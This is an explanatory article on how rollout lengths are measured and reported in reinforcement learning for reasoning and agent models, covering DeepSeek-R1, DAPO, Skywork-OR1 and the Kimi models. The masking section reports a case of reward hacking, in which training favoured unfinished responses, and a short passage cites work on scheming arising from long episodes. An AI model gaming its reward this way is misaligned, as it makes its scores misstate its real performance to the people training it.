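# Reported rollout lengths in reinforcement learning for reasoning and agentic language models

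## What a rollout is and how its length is measured

A rollout is one complete attempt by a language model at one training task, from the prompt to the final reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns a reward based on the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour like that of the successful attempts more likely. Since 2024, developers have used this method to train models that reason at length before answering. They also use it to train agents, which write code, search the web or operate software over many exchanges with a computer.

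The length of a rollout affects the cost of training and how much a model can learn from the rollout. Developers report length in tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes), turns, tool calls or minutes. Different ways of counting tokens can give lengths for the same rollout that differ by a factor of a hundred. Some developers publish only the maximum length they allowed, some publish an average, and many publish nothing.

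### How a rollout becomes an update

A language model first learns by predicting the next token across a large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL*, alternates between two phases. In the rollout phase, the current model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task in a batch, and each attempt earns a reward. In the update phase, an algorithm uses the attempts and their rewards to change the weights, and each such change is a training step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, gives 32 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts. Usage varies. The same report also uses "rollout" for a whole sampling phase that yields 8,192 outputs, and other authors use "step" for a single exchange between model and environment.

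The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes G attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group to obtain an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the model learns little or nothing from the group.

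When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, however long the rollout is. The algorithm itself can also increase length. *OR Else* (2026) cites Dr. GRPO, a corrected version whose developers identified a bias that can favour longer responses. One common form of the objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short wrong one. Growth in rollout length during training is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the tasks needed more thought.

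According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO also needs many attempts per task, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question, each with a maximum length of 1,024 tokens.

### Reasoning RL and agentic RL

In reasoning RL, the model receives a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and writes one long answer, which a checker scores. In agentic RL, the model writes something, an environment such as a file system, a browser or a game responds, and this cycle, called a turn, repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. *SAPO* (2026), for example, uses a household simulator in which the model writes reasoning and a command each turn, and only the command reaches the environment.

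In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) model training on single responses as a decision problem with a horizon of T = 1, where the episode ends when the model answers. Agentic training has T > 1, and the model observes only part of an environment that its actions can change. This horizon does not measure the amount of text. An answer of 30,000 tokens has a horizon of 1, while a three-turn game of tic-tac-toe has a horizon of 3. Wolfe's formulation treats every token as a separate action, so the 30,000-token answer is 30,000 actions long.

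The reward still often arrives only at the end. In *AgentGym-RL* (Zhang et al., 2025), a framework for training agents, the environment returns one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn, although the framework also allows intermediate rewards. Tool results enter the model's context, but trainers usually mask them when computing the update, so the model learns only from the tokens it wrote. Agentic rollouts therefore contain a lot of text that the model did not write but that still takes memory and time to process, and this is the main reason measures of their length differ.

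### The units of length

An agent might start from a prompt of 4,000 tokens and work for 50 turns. If it writes 400 tokens in each turn, including one tool call, and the tool returns 1,200 tokens, the agent generates 50 × 400 = 20,000 tokens in total. Its final context holds the prompt, the generated tokens and the tool results, which add up to 4,000 + 50 × 1,600 = 84,000 tokens.

The third token count covers every token the model processes, including repeats. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it resends the whole history at every turn. At turn k the model reads 4,000 + (k − 1) × 1,600 tokens. Over 50 turns it reads 200,000 tokens of repeated prompt and 1,960,000 tokens of accumulated history, or 2,160,000 in all. The 20,000 generated tokens bring the total to 2,180,000.

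| Measure | Value in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 20,000 | Tool output and the work of reading it |
| Final context length | 84,000 | Re-reading, and any history dropped on the way |
| Processed tokens | About 2.2 million | Savings when the server reuses earlier work |
| Turns | 50 | How much text a turn contains |
| Tool calls | 50 | Reasoning between calls, and the size of results |
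| Wall-clock time | Depends on hardware and tools | How much the model wrote or read |

Generated tokens are the natural unit for reasoning RL, where they make up nearly the whole rollout. Some researchers prefer them for agents too. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models as coding agents on 100 contest problems in four programming languages. They counted only output tokens because generating text is slow, whereas a server with prefix caching can reuse its work on text it has already read at the next turn. The count includes reasoning that a commercial provider hides from the user but still bills for. Each model family splits text into tokens differently, however, and Wu and colleagues note that no single tokenizer covers all five of their models, so 20,000 tokens from one developer may not be the same amount of text as 20,000 from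 another.

Context length determines whether a rollout fits in memory. In *EARL*, a paper on systems for training agents, Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) distinguish turn-level context length, the tokens within one round of interaction, from episode-level context length, the cumulative tokens across the whole episode. In the example, these are 1,600 and 84,000 tokens. The difference mattered when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe in episodes of about three turns. Responses in individual turns grew steadily, and by training step 13 the episode had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The system began to cut the model's reasoning short, and learning collapsed after step 15. Turn-level length grew only moderately, so tracking it alone would not have revealed an obvious cause for the failure.

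The number of processed tokens grows fastest as a rollout gets longer. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes this growth as quadratic in the number of steps for a single agent. Extending the example from 50 turns to 100 would roughly double the generated tokens, to 40,000, and the final context, to 164,000, but it would almost quadruple the processed tokens, to 8.36 million. Caching avoids much of this computation. With a perfect cache, the server would compute each token in the 50-turn rollout only once, about 83,000 in total, and read the remaining 2.1 million from storage, which takes little compute.

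Cache reads are cheap per token, but they can still make up much of a rollout's cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and examined the costs of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail. Cache reads were the largest category in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' decision to leave out input tokens, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language that Wu and colleagues tested, the median run read fewer than 20,000 input tokens, while the software issues could take millions. The number of generated tokens is a fair proxy for cost on short rollouts but leaves out a large part of it on long ones.

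Turns and tool calls are easier to compare across tokenizers than tokens are, but counting them gives less information about content. One turn may hold several tool calls. In a run that Bai and colleagues traced, the agent read a test file and created a new one in the same turn. A single action may also take several turns. Wu and colleagues count running a test, reading the output and correcting the code as three turns that make up one bug fix. A long rollout may also contain few tool calls. Wolfe describes a mathematics project, ToRL, that mostly allowed one code execution per problem, so a rollout could contain pages of reasoning but only one tool call.

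Wall-clock time depends on how much the model generates and on the speed of everything around it. When Google's Gemma model solved the contest problems in Python, the median run length was 11,099 tokens and the median time was 153 seconds. In Java, the median length was slightly higher, at 11,552 tokens, but the median time was only 95 seconds.

### Limits, test settings and context windows

Rollouts can be much shorter than the length limit. Wu and colleagues allowed 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. In the same 18 of 20 combinations, at most one run in a hundred used all 40 turns, so the limit is a poor estimate of the typical length. The exceptions were Gemma and Qwen writing OCaml, a less common language, where 22 and 11 runs in a hundred did. In the tic-tac-toe training, however, the actual length soon matched the limit. The DeepSeek-R1 report gives both the limit, which was 32,768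 tokens and later rose to 65,536, and a curve of average response length on the training set.

A figure for actual rollout length needs to specify which statistic it is, such as a mean or median, because a few very long attempts can pull the mean far above the typical length. Qwen's Python runs had a mean of 18,786 output tokens and a median of 2,830.

Figures from evaluation are another frequent source of error. The results of Wu and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues describe finished models and do not directly show how long those models' training rollouts were. Rollout lengths in training and evaluation can differ by design. According to Wolfe, the AgentGym-RL team trained its agents in three phases with budgets of 8, 12 and 15 turns, and the trained agents benefited from extra turns at test time. Training and evaluation figures are also easily mixed when data are scarce, as in the Oxford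 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It estimates that training episodes for models of that period were longer than 10,000 tokens, based on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains of up to 32,000 tokens and the model's use of about 12,000 tokens on AIME, a mathematics competition used as a test. The estimate is reasonable for its purpose, but the larger number corresponds to a training limit and the smaller to a realised length in evaluation, and neither is an average over training.

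The context window is the most tokens a model can process at once. Developers advertise it prominently, but a model with a million-token window may have been trained on much shorter rollouts, or on longer ones. Hardware often limits rollout length in training. Tan and colleagues, for example, set their limit at 8,192 tokens because of GPU memory. The window also has to hold the prompt, which leaves less room for the answer. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested models with a 4,000-token window and a generation budget of 3,000 tokens. A rollout's total length can also exceed the window, because some agents replace older history with a summary and continue.

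### Why the figures matter

The most immediate reason to know rollout lengths is that longer rollouts take more memory and time to train on. Tan and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion parameters, doubling the context from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raises the memory for a training batch from 97 to 354 gigabytes. While training a model of over 200 billion parameters at 32,000 tokens, they had to move nearly a terabyte of intermediate data between machines, which took more than 20 minutes and over a quarter of each iteration. These demands also grow with the number of attempts in a group. Sixteen attempts like the one in the 50-turn example would generate 320,000 tokens for one task.

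Long rollouts also yield little information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece notes that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. Over 20,000 generated tokens, that is 0.00005 bits per token, compared with the author's estimate of about 3 bits per token late in pre-training. The comparison concerns the most a model could learn, and scores for partial success would raise that limit. The author could only guess at the episode lengths used by leading laboratories, because "they don't usually publish this information".

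Forecasters face the same gap. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by enabling them to use longer outputs productively, which would make further progress depend on rising running costs. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Forecasts often express capability as the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time, but this is a poor substitute for token counts. Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation, 0.32, between experts' estimates of how long a software issue would take a person and the number of tokens agents used on it.

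Rollout length also interests some AI safety researchers, who ask whether training on long tasks could give a model goals that extend beyond the task. *Scheming AIs* (2023) offers the intuition that training on fairly long episodes makes such goals at least somewhat more likely.

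## DeepSeek-R1 and the open reasoning projects of 2025

Much of the public record on rollout lengths in reasoning RL dates from 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, described its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same month. DeepSeek published its length limits but not its training data or many of its settings. Other groups then tried to reproduce the results on smaller models and had to find workable settings by experiment. Several reported both their length limits and the lengths their rollouts reached.

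### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, not on the length of the response.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 tokens for the remaining 2,200 steps. If every rollout had reached its limit, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens. The questions were short, averaging 122 tokens in mathematics and about 420 in logic, so the model's output made up most of a long rollout.

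The report describes a steady rise in average response length during training, with the model "generating hundreds to thousands of tokens" per problem. This suggests that the average was well below the limit, but the wording is too imprecise to calculate the ratio of one to the other.

When DeepSeek doubled the limit on rollout length at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped, and the report attributes the jump to the change. Some rollouts must still have been reaching the old limit. A single update changes the weights only slightly, so the sudden rise probably came from attempts that the old limit would have cut off before they reached an answer. A limit can therefore lower a model's accuracy even when the average rollout is much shorter, because a minority of attempts reach it. Over the whole run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

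DeepSeek's choice of algorithm also left room for responses to grow. Trainers often penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. In PPO, an older algorithm, the penalty applies to every token and adds up over the response. According to the report, this can implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing. DeepSeek used GRPO, which puts the penalty directly into the training objective, and also replaced the earlier copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

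R1's training began with fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions in a conversational style, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used the same batch size as R1-Zero and a rollout limit of 32,768 tokens, and the report mentions no later increase. The second kept most of the first stage's settings, so its limit was probably 32,768 too. It lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used rewards based on human preferences. The report also gives a maximum sequence length of 8,192 tokens for training the reward models, which score answers for helpfulness and safety. This limit did not apply to rollouts.

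The data DeepSeek collected between R1's two stages give a rough idea of how long rollouts actually were. DeepSeek had the model from the end of the first stage answer a large set of reasoning problems several times each, and kept about 600,000 correct responses for further fine-tuning. The mathematics responses averaged 6,094 tokens and the code responses 7,436, or 19% and 23% of the first stage's length limit. The average in training was probably higher, because DeepSeek discarded wrong answers and hard-to-read responses, and failed attempts often run long.

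R1 could not use tools, and DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1 that used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, up from about 12,000 for the previous version. Both figures come from evaluation. The increase may reflect longer rollouts in training, but the maximum and average training lengths can't be determined from these figures.

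### Realised length as a share of the limit

Some replication projects began, like R1-Zero, with a base model that wrote short answers. Others began with one of DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses and that already wrote at length. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the distilled models' responses to AIME problems averaged more than 10,000 tokens before any further training.

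DAPO, a project led by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, belongs to the first group. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*DAPO*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 17,000 mathematics problems. Responses could reach 16,384 tokens without penalty, with a maximum of 20,480. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, reports that DAPO's training responses settled at around 5,000 tokens. It gives the limit as 16,000 tokens, which corresponds to the penalty-free length rather than the maximum.

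The survey also covers Light-R1, which had a limit of 24,000 tokens and responses that settled at about 9,000. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that response length grew steadily throughout reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000 tokens. Skywork-OR1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, comprised three models, each with its own schedule.

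| Project | Starting model | Length limit in training (tokens) | Realised length in training | Realised length ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Base, 32B | 16,384 without penalty; 20,480 in all | About 5,000 | 31%; 24% |
| Light-R1 | Distilled, 14B | 24,000 | About 9,000 | 38% |
| DeepScaleR | Distilled, 1.5B | 8,000, then 16,000, then 24,000 | – | – |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Distilled, 7B | 8,000, then 16,000, then 32,000 | – | – |
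| Skywork-OR1-7B | Distilled, 7B | 16,000, then 32,000 | – | – |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distilled, 32B | 16,000, then 24,000 | – | – |

In the two projects where typical rollout length can be compared with the limit, the typical rollout used between a quarter and two-fifths of the allowed tokens, so an estimate of training compute based on the limit would be far too high. DAPO, for example, sampled 8,192 responses at a time, or about 41 million tokens at the typical length and 168 million at the hard limit. Two projects are too few to establish a general rule, and both typical lengths are the survey's approximations.

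The highest limit in a schedule can also be misleading, because it may apply to only a small part of training. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained for 2,160 steps, and only the last 420 allowed 32,000 tokens. Its average limit over all steps was about 16,400. The 32B model's training limit never exceeded 24,000 tokens, but He and colleagues evaluated it with a limit of 32,768.

### What truncation does to the reward

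A response that reaches the length limit has no final answer, so an automatic checker treats it as wrong. In Skywork-OR1, a truncated response earned 0, the same as a wrong one. In DAPO's basic reward, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1. Yu and colleagues argue that penalizing truncated responses this way adds noise, because valid reasoning that runs too long may receive the same penalty as bad reasoning.

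He and colleagues express the effect as a product. If p is the probability that a response to a problem finishes within the limit, and a is the accuracy of the responses that finish, then

expected reward = p × a

Training can therefore raise the reward by making answers better or by making them shorter. If 60% of responses finish and 60% of those are correct, the average reward is 0.36. Raising the share that finish to 90% raises the average reward to 0.54, even if accuracy among the finished responses stays the same.

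At the start of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's training, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of responses were truncated. Over the first 100 steps that share fell sharply and overall training accuracy rose, but accuracy among the finished responses dropped. The drop may be partly a selection effect, since the finished responses now included solutions to harder problems that had previously run past the limit. After step 100, accuracy among the finished responses also began to improve slightly.

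Scoring truncated responses as failures does not always shorten them. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on a simple reward, and their responses grew until they exceeded the context window. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, then declined. Tan and colleagues had a similar outcome when they trained tic-tac-toe agents, whose learning collapsed once their episodes reached the limit.

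Some projects therefore built length into the reward. Light-R1 used a scheme that favours concise responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong, the idea being that a failed attempt may have needed more thought. DAPO added a penalty to the correctness reward, which depends on the response length L:

- For L up to 16,384 tokens, the penalty is 0.
- For L between 16,384 and 20,480, it is (16,384 − L) / 4,096.
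- Beyond 20,480, it is −1.

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A response cut off at 20,480 tokens without an answer receives −1 − 1 = −2. The penalty starts before the hard limit and grows gradually, so a correct answer just over 16,384 tokens loses very little. When Yu and colleagues added this penalty to a system that already included two other changes, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38% to 41%.

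### Masking truncated rollouts

Another remedy is masking, which excludes truncated responses from the update so that they neither reward nor penalise the model. Developers of coding agents face a similar choice when rollouts run too long. For reasoning models, He and colleagues compared three approaches on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit. One used no mask. The other two gave truncated responses an advantage of zero, but only one of them counted those responses in the group's mean and standard deviation.

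The difference shows up in a group of four responses, of which one is correct, one is wrong and two are truncated. The GRPO formula from the previous section gives these advantages:

| Response | No mask | Masked, but counted in the group statistics | Masked and left out of the group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Each truncated response | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

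When truncated responses were left out entirely, accuracy among the finished responses rose, as intended, but the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. Judging from the table, this probably happens because a wrong answer carries a negative advantage and an unfinished one carries none, so on a problem the model is likely to get wrong, training favours responses that never finish. Masking the truncated responses but keeping them in the group statistics gave results between those of the other two approaches.

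The researchers then tested all three models on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for most responses to finish. All three were equally accurate, but the model trained without a mask used fewer tokens. Its response length and accuracy still rose together in the next stage, when the limit was raised. Skywork-OR1's final recipe therefore used no mask.

DAPO's results, by contrast, seem to favor masking truncated responses. When Yu and colleagues made this their first change to plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%, and they found that training became much more stable.

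The starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Skywork-OR1 began with a model that wrote long answers and a limit that cut off about 40% of them, so masking removed a large part of each batch, along with a useful incentive to write more concisely. DAPO began with a base model and a limit far above its typical response length, so truncated responses were probably less common, and penalising them may have added more noise than useful incentive. The tests also measured different things, since He and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether masking helped after the limit was raised. Neither result is enough to tell whether masking would help other models, because each comes from one family of training runs, judged mainly on a small set of competition problems.

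### Why developers raised limits in stages

Training started with a low limit mainly to save time. When the system waits for a whole batch to finish, the few longest responses hold up the rest. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on another open mathematics model, gives this reason for its own schedule, which it based on those of DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1. A low limit shortens each round of training and pushes the model to write concisely, because responses over the limit count as failures. The developers then raised the limit because complex problems need longer reasoning.

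He and colleagues tested whether raising the length limit in stages saves training time. They trained a distilled 7B model twice, once with a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout and once with a limit of 8,000 that rose to 16,000 at step 540. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit did, and within about 500 further steps the run had caught up with the other. Both eventually reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

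A low starting limit seems mostly to have removed unnecessary text from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's responses, although such a limit could teach a model to stop reasoning too early. After the first training stage, which had an 8,000-token limit, the model was tested on AIME 2024 with 32,000 tokens available. Its average response had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. These are evaluation figures, so dividing them by the 8,000-token training limit would not give a realised share. In the next two stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved.

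The later growth does not seem to come from the length bias in GRPO that the previous section described. Skywork-OR1 and DAPO both stopped dividing each response's contribution by its length, and responses still grew. Yu and colleagues found that training with this division did too little to discourage long responses full of gibberish or repetition, and that removing it led to healthier growth. They also warn that length can stagnate or fall for long periods of training, so they monitored it alongside accuracy on a separate set of problems.

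Other developers soon used staged limits too. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, describes successive limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which its developers say they arrived at independently of Skywork-OR1. The Chinese company MiniMax extended the limit for its M1 model in stages towards 80,000 tokens, and the French company Mistral also raised the limit in stages for its reasoning model Magistral.

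Raising the length limit in stages could serve different purposes. Projects that started from distilled models used the first stage to shorten responses and later stages to let them grow. R1-Zero started from a base model with no long responses to shorten, and DeepSeek raised its limit only after nearly four-fifths of the training steps, when the model's reasoning had grown long enough to reach it.

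### What later models do

These schedules are now mostly of historical interest, though their methods are still used. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, each trained with a single fixed length limit in reinforcement learning. The limit was 16,384 tokens for the version that answers directly and 40,960 for the version that reasons first, both including the prompt. Each training worker could process only one rollout at a time at the higher limit, compared with two at the lower limit. Developers were already using limits in this range in early 2025, and the higher one is below R1-Zero's final limit of 65,536. A single small family is weak evidence about the largest models, but it shows that a newer model need not have a higher limit.

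*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) also uses staged limits, but for the documents a model reads instead of the answers it writes. It trains the model to find and condense evidence in texts of up to 32,000, then 64,000, then 128,000 tokens. In the last stage, the 7B version has a total limit of 133,120 tokens, twice R1-Zero's highest limit. The model can generate at most 2,048 of those tokens, or about 1.5%, and the rest are input. This output limit is far lower than that of any 2025 project in the table.

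DeepSeek's later models, V3.2 and V4, also learn to act as agents. The ratios from 2025 apply only to reasoning RL, where a length limit effectively limited how much the model could reason.

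## Moonshot's Kimi models, from k1.5 to K3

Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 in the same month as DeepSeek-R1 and has since moved from reinforcement learning for reasoning to agents. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the context length it reported using in reinforcement learning rose from 128,000 tokens to about a million. It has published much less about how much of that context its rollouts used. Most of its exact step counts, token averages and running times describe finished models rather than training rollouts.

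| Model | Reported about reinforcement learning | Reported about evaluation or use |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | Context window of 128,000 tokens | Benchmark scores |
| Kimi-Researcher (June 2025) | Single rollouts of more than 50 iterations | Average of 23 steps and over 200 web addresses per task |
| K2 and K2 Thinking (2025) | Token budgets that depend on the problem | 200–300 tool calls in a row |
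| K2.5 (February 2026) | Alternating token budgets; a limit on sequential steps across parallel agents | 256,000-token context; limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps |
| K3 (July 2026) | Agentic RL at a million tokens | 100-turn limit on one test; runs of 24 and 48 hours |

### Kimi k1.5 and partial rollouts

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that Moonshot extended the context window for reinforcement learning to 128,000 tokens and that performance kept improving as the context grew. A mathematics problem uses little of that window, so a response could be about twice R1-Zero's final length limit.

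Moonshot had a theoretical reason to want long responses. Some earlier systems solved problems by building a tree of partial solutions, using a second model to rate each one and expanding the most promising. Such a tree can also be written out as one long text, so Moonshot expected that a model could learn to search within its own answer by trying an approach, noticing an error and going back. The number of tokens in the answer would then limit how much the model could search.

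Moonshot assigned credit based on the final answer, without a value network, which is a model that estimates how promising a partial answer is. A value network would penalise a wrong step even if the model later recovered from it, and Moonshot wanted the model to learn from these recoveries. Making and correcting mistakes takes extra tokens, so this choice probably favoured longer rollouts.

To keep the longest responses from holding up a whole batch, Moonshot used partial rollouts, which spread one long attempt over several rounds of training:

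1. In each round, the system gives every rollout a fixed budget of new tokens.
2. It scores the rollouts that finish within the budget.
3. It saves the unfinished ones.
4. In the next round, the updated model continues each saved rollout from where it stopped, with a new budget.
5. This repeats until the rollout finishes or reaches the overall length limit.

With a hypothetical budget of 32,000 tokens per round, an 80,000-token response would take three rounds, of 32,000, 32,000 and 16,000 tokens. The system would never wait for more than 32,000 new tokens in a round, and it would not regenerate the earlier parts. The budget per round therefore does not limit a response's total length, and anyone who read it as a limit would underestimate the length of this rollout by 60%.

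With partial rollouts, three successive versions of the model would have written parts of the 80,000-token answer. This is a drawback because many reinforcement learning methods work best on text that the current version wrote. Moonshot derived its training objective in a form that can also use text from earlier versions.

Responses became much longer during k1.5's training. Performance improved with them, but Moonshot considered some of the growth to be overthinking and added a reward for brevity. The reward compares each response with the others in its group:

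λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives λ, and a wrong one receives the lower of λ and 0. In a group with correct responses of 4,000 and 12,000 tokens and wrong responses of 8,000 and 20,000, the correct responses receive 0.5 and 0, and the wrong ones receive 0 and −0.5. Moonshot multiplies these values by a weight and adds them to the reward for correctness.

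The k1.5 penalty applies to answers of any length, whereas DAPO's started at 16,384 tokens. If the longest correct answer to an easy problem has 2,000 tokens, it still receives −0.5 for its length. Moonshot wanted shorter answers in general, while Light-R1 favoured longer ones when the answer was wrong.

Moonshot trained without the length reward at first, because early experiments suggested that it could slow learning, and then applied it at a constant strength. An average length over the whole run would therefore mix two incentives. Training also moved from easier problems to harder ones. Moonshot sampled each problem in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate on it, so a problem the model solved 20% of the time came up four times as often as one it solved 80% of the time. Harder problems usually need longer answers, so these choices probably lengthened the average rollout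 even where the model's answers to a given problem stayed the same length.

### Kimi-Researcher

Kimi-Researcher is an agent that searches the web, reads pages and runs code to answer research questions. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), reports that the agent takes an average of 23 reasoning steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task. That is almost nine addresses per step, which is possible because its search tool works in parallel. The announcement does not tie either number to training, so both are best treated as describing the agent in use rather than during training.

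Moonshot found that an agent that keeps every page it reads can exceed its context limit within 10 iterations, or turns. It therefore trained the agent with a context manager, which keeps important information and discards documents that are no longer needed. This extended a single rollout to more than 50 iterations. Moonshot gives this figure to show what the context manager made possible, not as an average.

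In an early experiment, a model trained with context management used 30% more iterations than one trained without it, and performed better. The length of an agent's rollouts therefore depends on how the surrounding software manages context as well as on task difficulty.

Moonshot also gave the agent a reason to finish quickly. When an attempt succeeds, the reward for step i is

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the outcome, T is the number of steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step receives the full reward, and earlier steps receive less the further they are from the end. The announcement does not give the value of γ. With γ = 0.95 and r = 1, the rewards would be:

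| Steps in the successful attempt | Reward for the first step | Reward for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

If the same opening search can lead to success in either 10 steps or 50, its reward is almost eight times as large in the shorter attempt. This pressure toward shorter attempts depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, the first step of a 50-step attempt would still receive a reward of 0.61. Context management and the decaying reward pushed rollout length in opposite directions, and their combined effect on the average length is hard to estimate without knowing γ.

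### K2 and K2 Thinking

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 as a general model that could use tools but did not reason at length before answering. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments. It also describes a system that generated tools, agents and tasks to produce large numbers of tool-use demonstrations. These were finished examples for the model to imitate, so their length would not show how long the model's own attempts were.

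Moonshot gave K2 64 attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones, to reduce the computation needed for long contexts. DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar architecture, has 128. Moonshot calculated that doubling K2's heads would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens, while tests on smaller models showed only a slight benefit. Moonshot justified the decision by the needs of agents in use, but the reduction in computation should also apply to training, because producing rollouts requires running the model.

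K2's training restricted length in some form. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) cites Moonshot's work on k1.5 and K2 for the finding that setting a token budget for each problem leads a model to reason more concisely. Because these budgets vary by problem, even a published example would not give a single length limit for all of K2's training.

Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons between tool calls, in November 2025. It advertised the model as able to make 200–300 tool calls in a row without human help. That figure describes the finished model in use. The K2.5 report calls K2 Thinking "capable of hundreds of reasoning steps" in a passage about how slowly such agents run. A model might reach 300 calls because its training included rollouts of that length, or because what it learned on shorter rollouts still worked on longer ones. The Kimi-Researcher results show that context management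 can also extend a run well beyond the point where the agent would otherwise have to stop.

### Token budgets and length overfitting in K2.5

While working on K2.5, Moonshot found that models trained under rigid token budgets often failed to use larger budgets later, a problem it calls length overfitting. The models kept to the short reasoning they had learned, even on problems that needed more.

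This seems to conflict with the Skywork-OR1 results, in which response length and accuracy rose as soon as the limit was raised. But the Skywork-OR1 team kept training at the higher limit, so the model could learn to use the extra space. When the team raised the limit only at test time, responses stayed short. Further training may therefore reverse length overfitting.

Moonshot's solution, Toggle, alternates between two phases, switching after a fixed number of iterations. In the budget-limited phase, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within the problem's token budget. In the other phase, the model may use up to the maximum token limit, and every correct answer earns the reward.

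Moonshot sets each problem's budget once, at the start of training, to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers. It enforces the budget only on problems where the model's average accuracy has reached a threshold, so that the model does not learn to be brief before it can solve them.

In an example with invented settings, a model attempts a problem eight times, and its five correct answers are 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 14,000 and 30,000 tokens long. If the budget is the 60th percentile of those lengths, it is 10,000 tokens. The model's accuracy is 62.5%, above a threshold of 50%, so the budget applies and the two longest correct answers receive no reward.

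K2.5's training objective subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. In the budget-limited phase, three of the eight attempts earn a reward and the mean is 0.375, so the correct 30,000-token answer scores 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 and training discourages it. In the unrestricted phase, the same answer scores 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 and training encourages it. If only two of the eight attempts had been correct, both would have earned the full reward in either phase.

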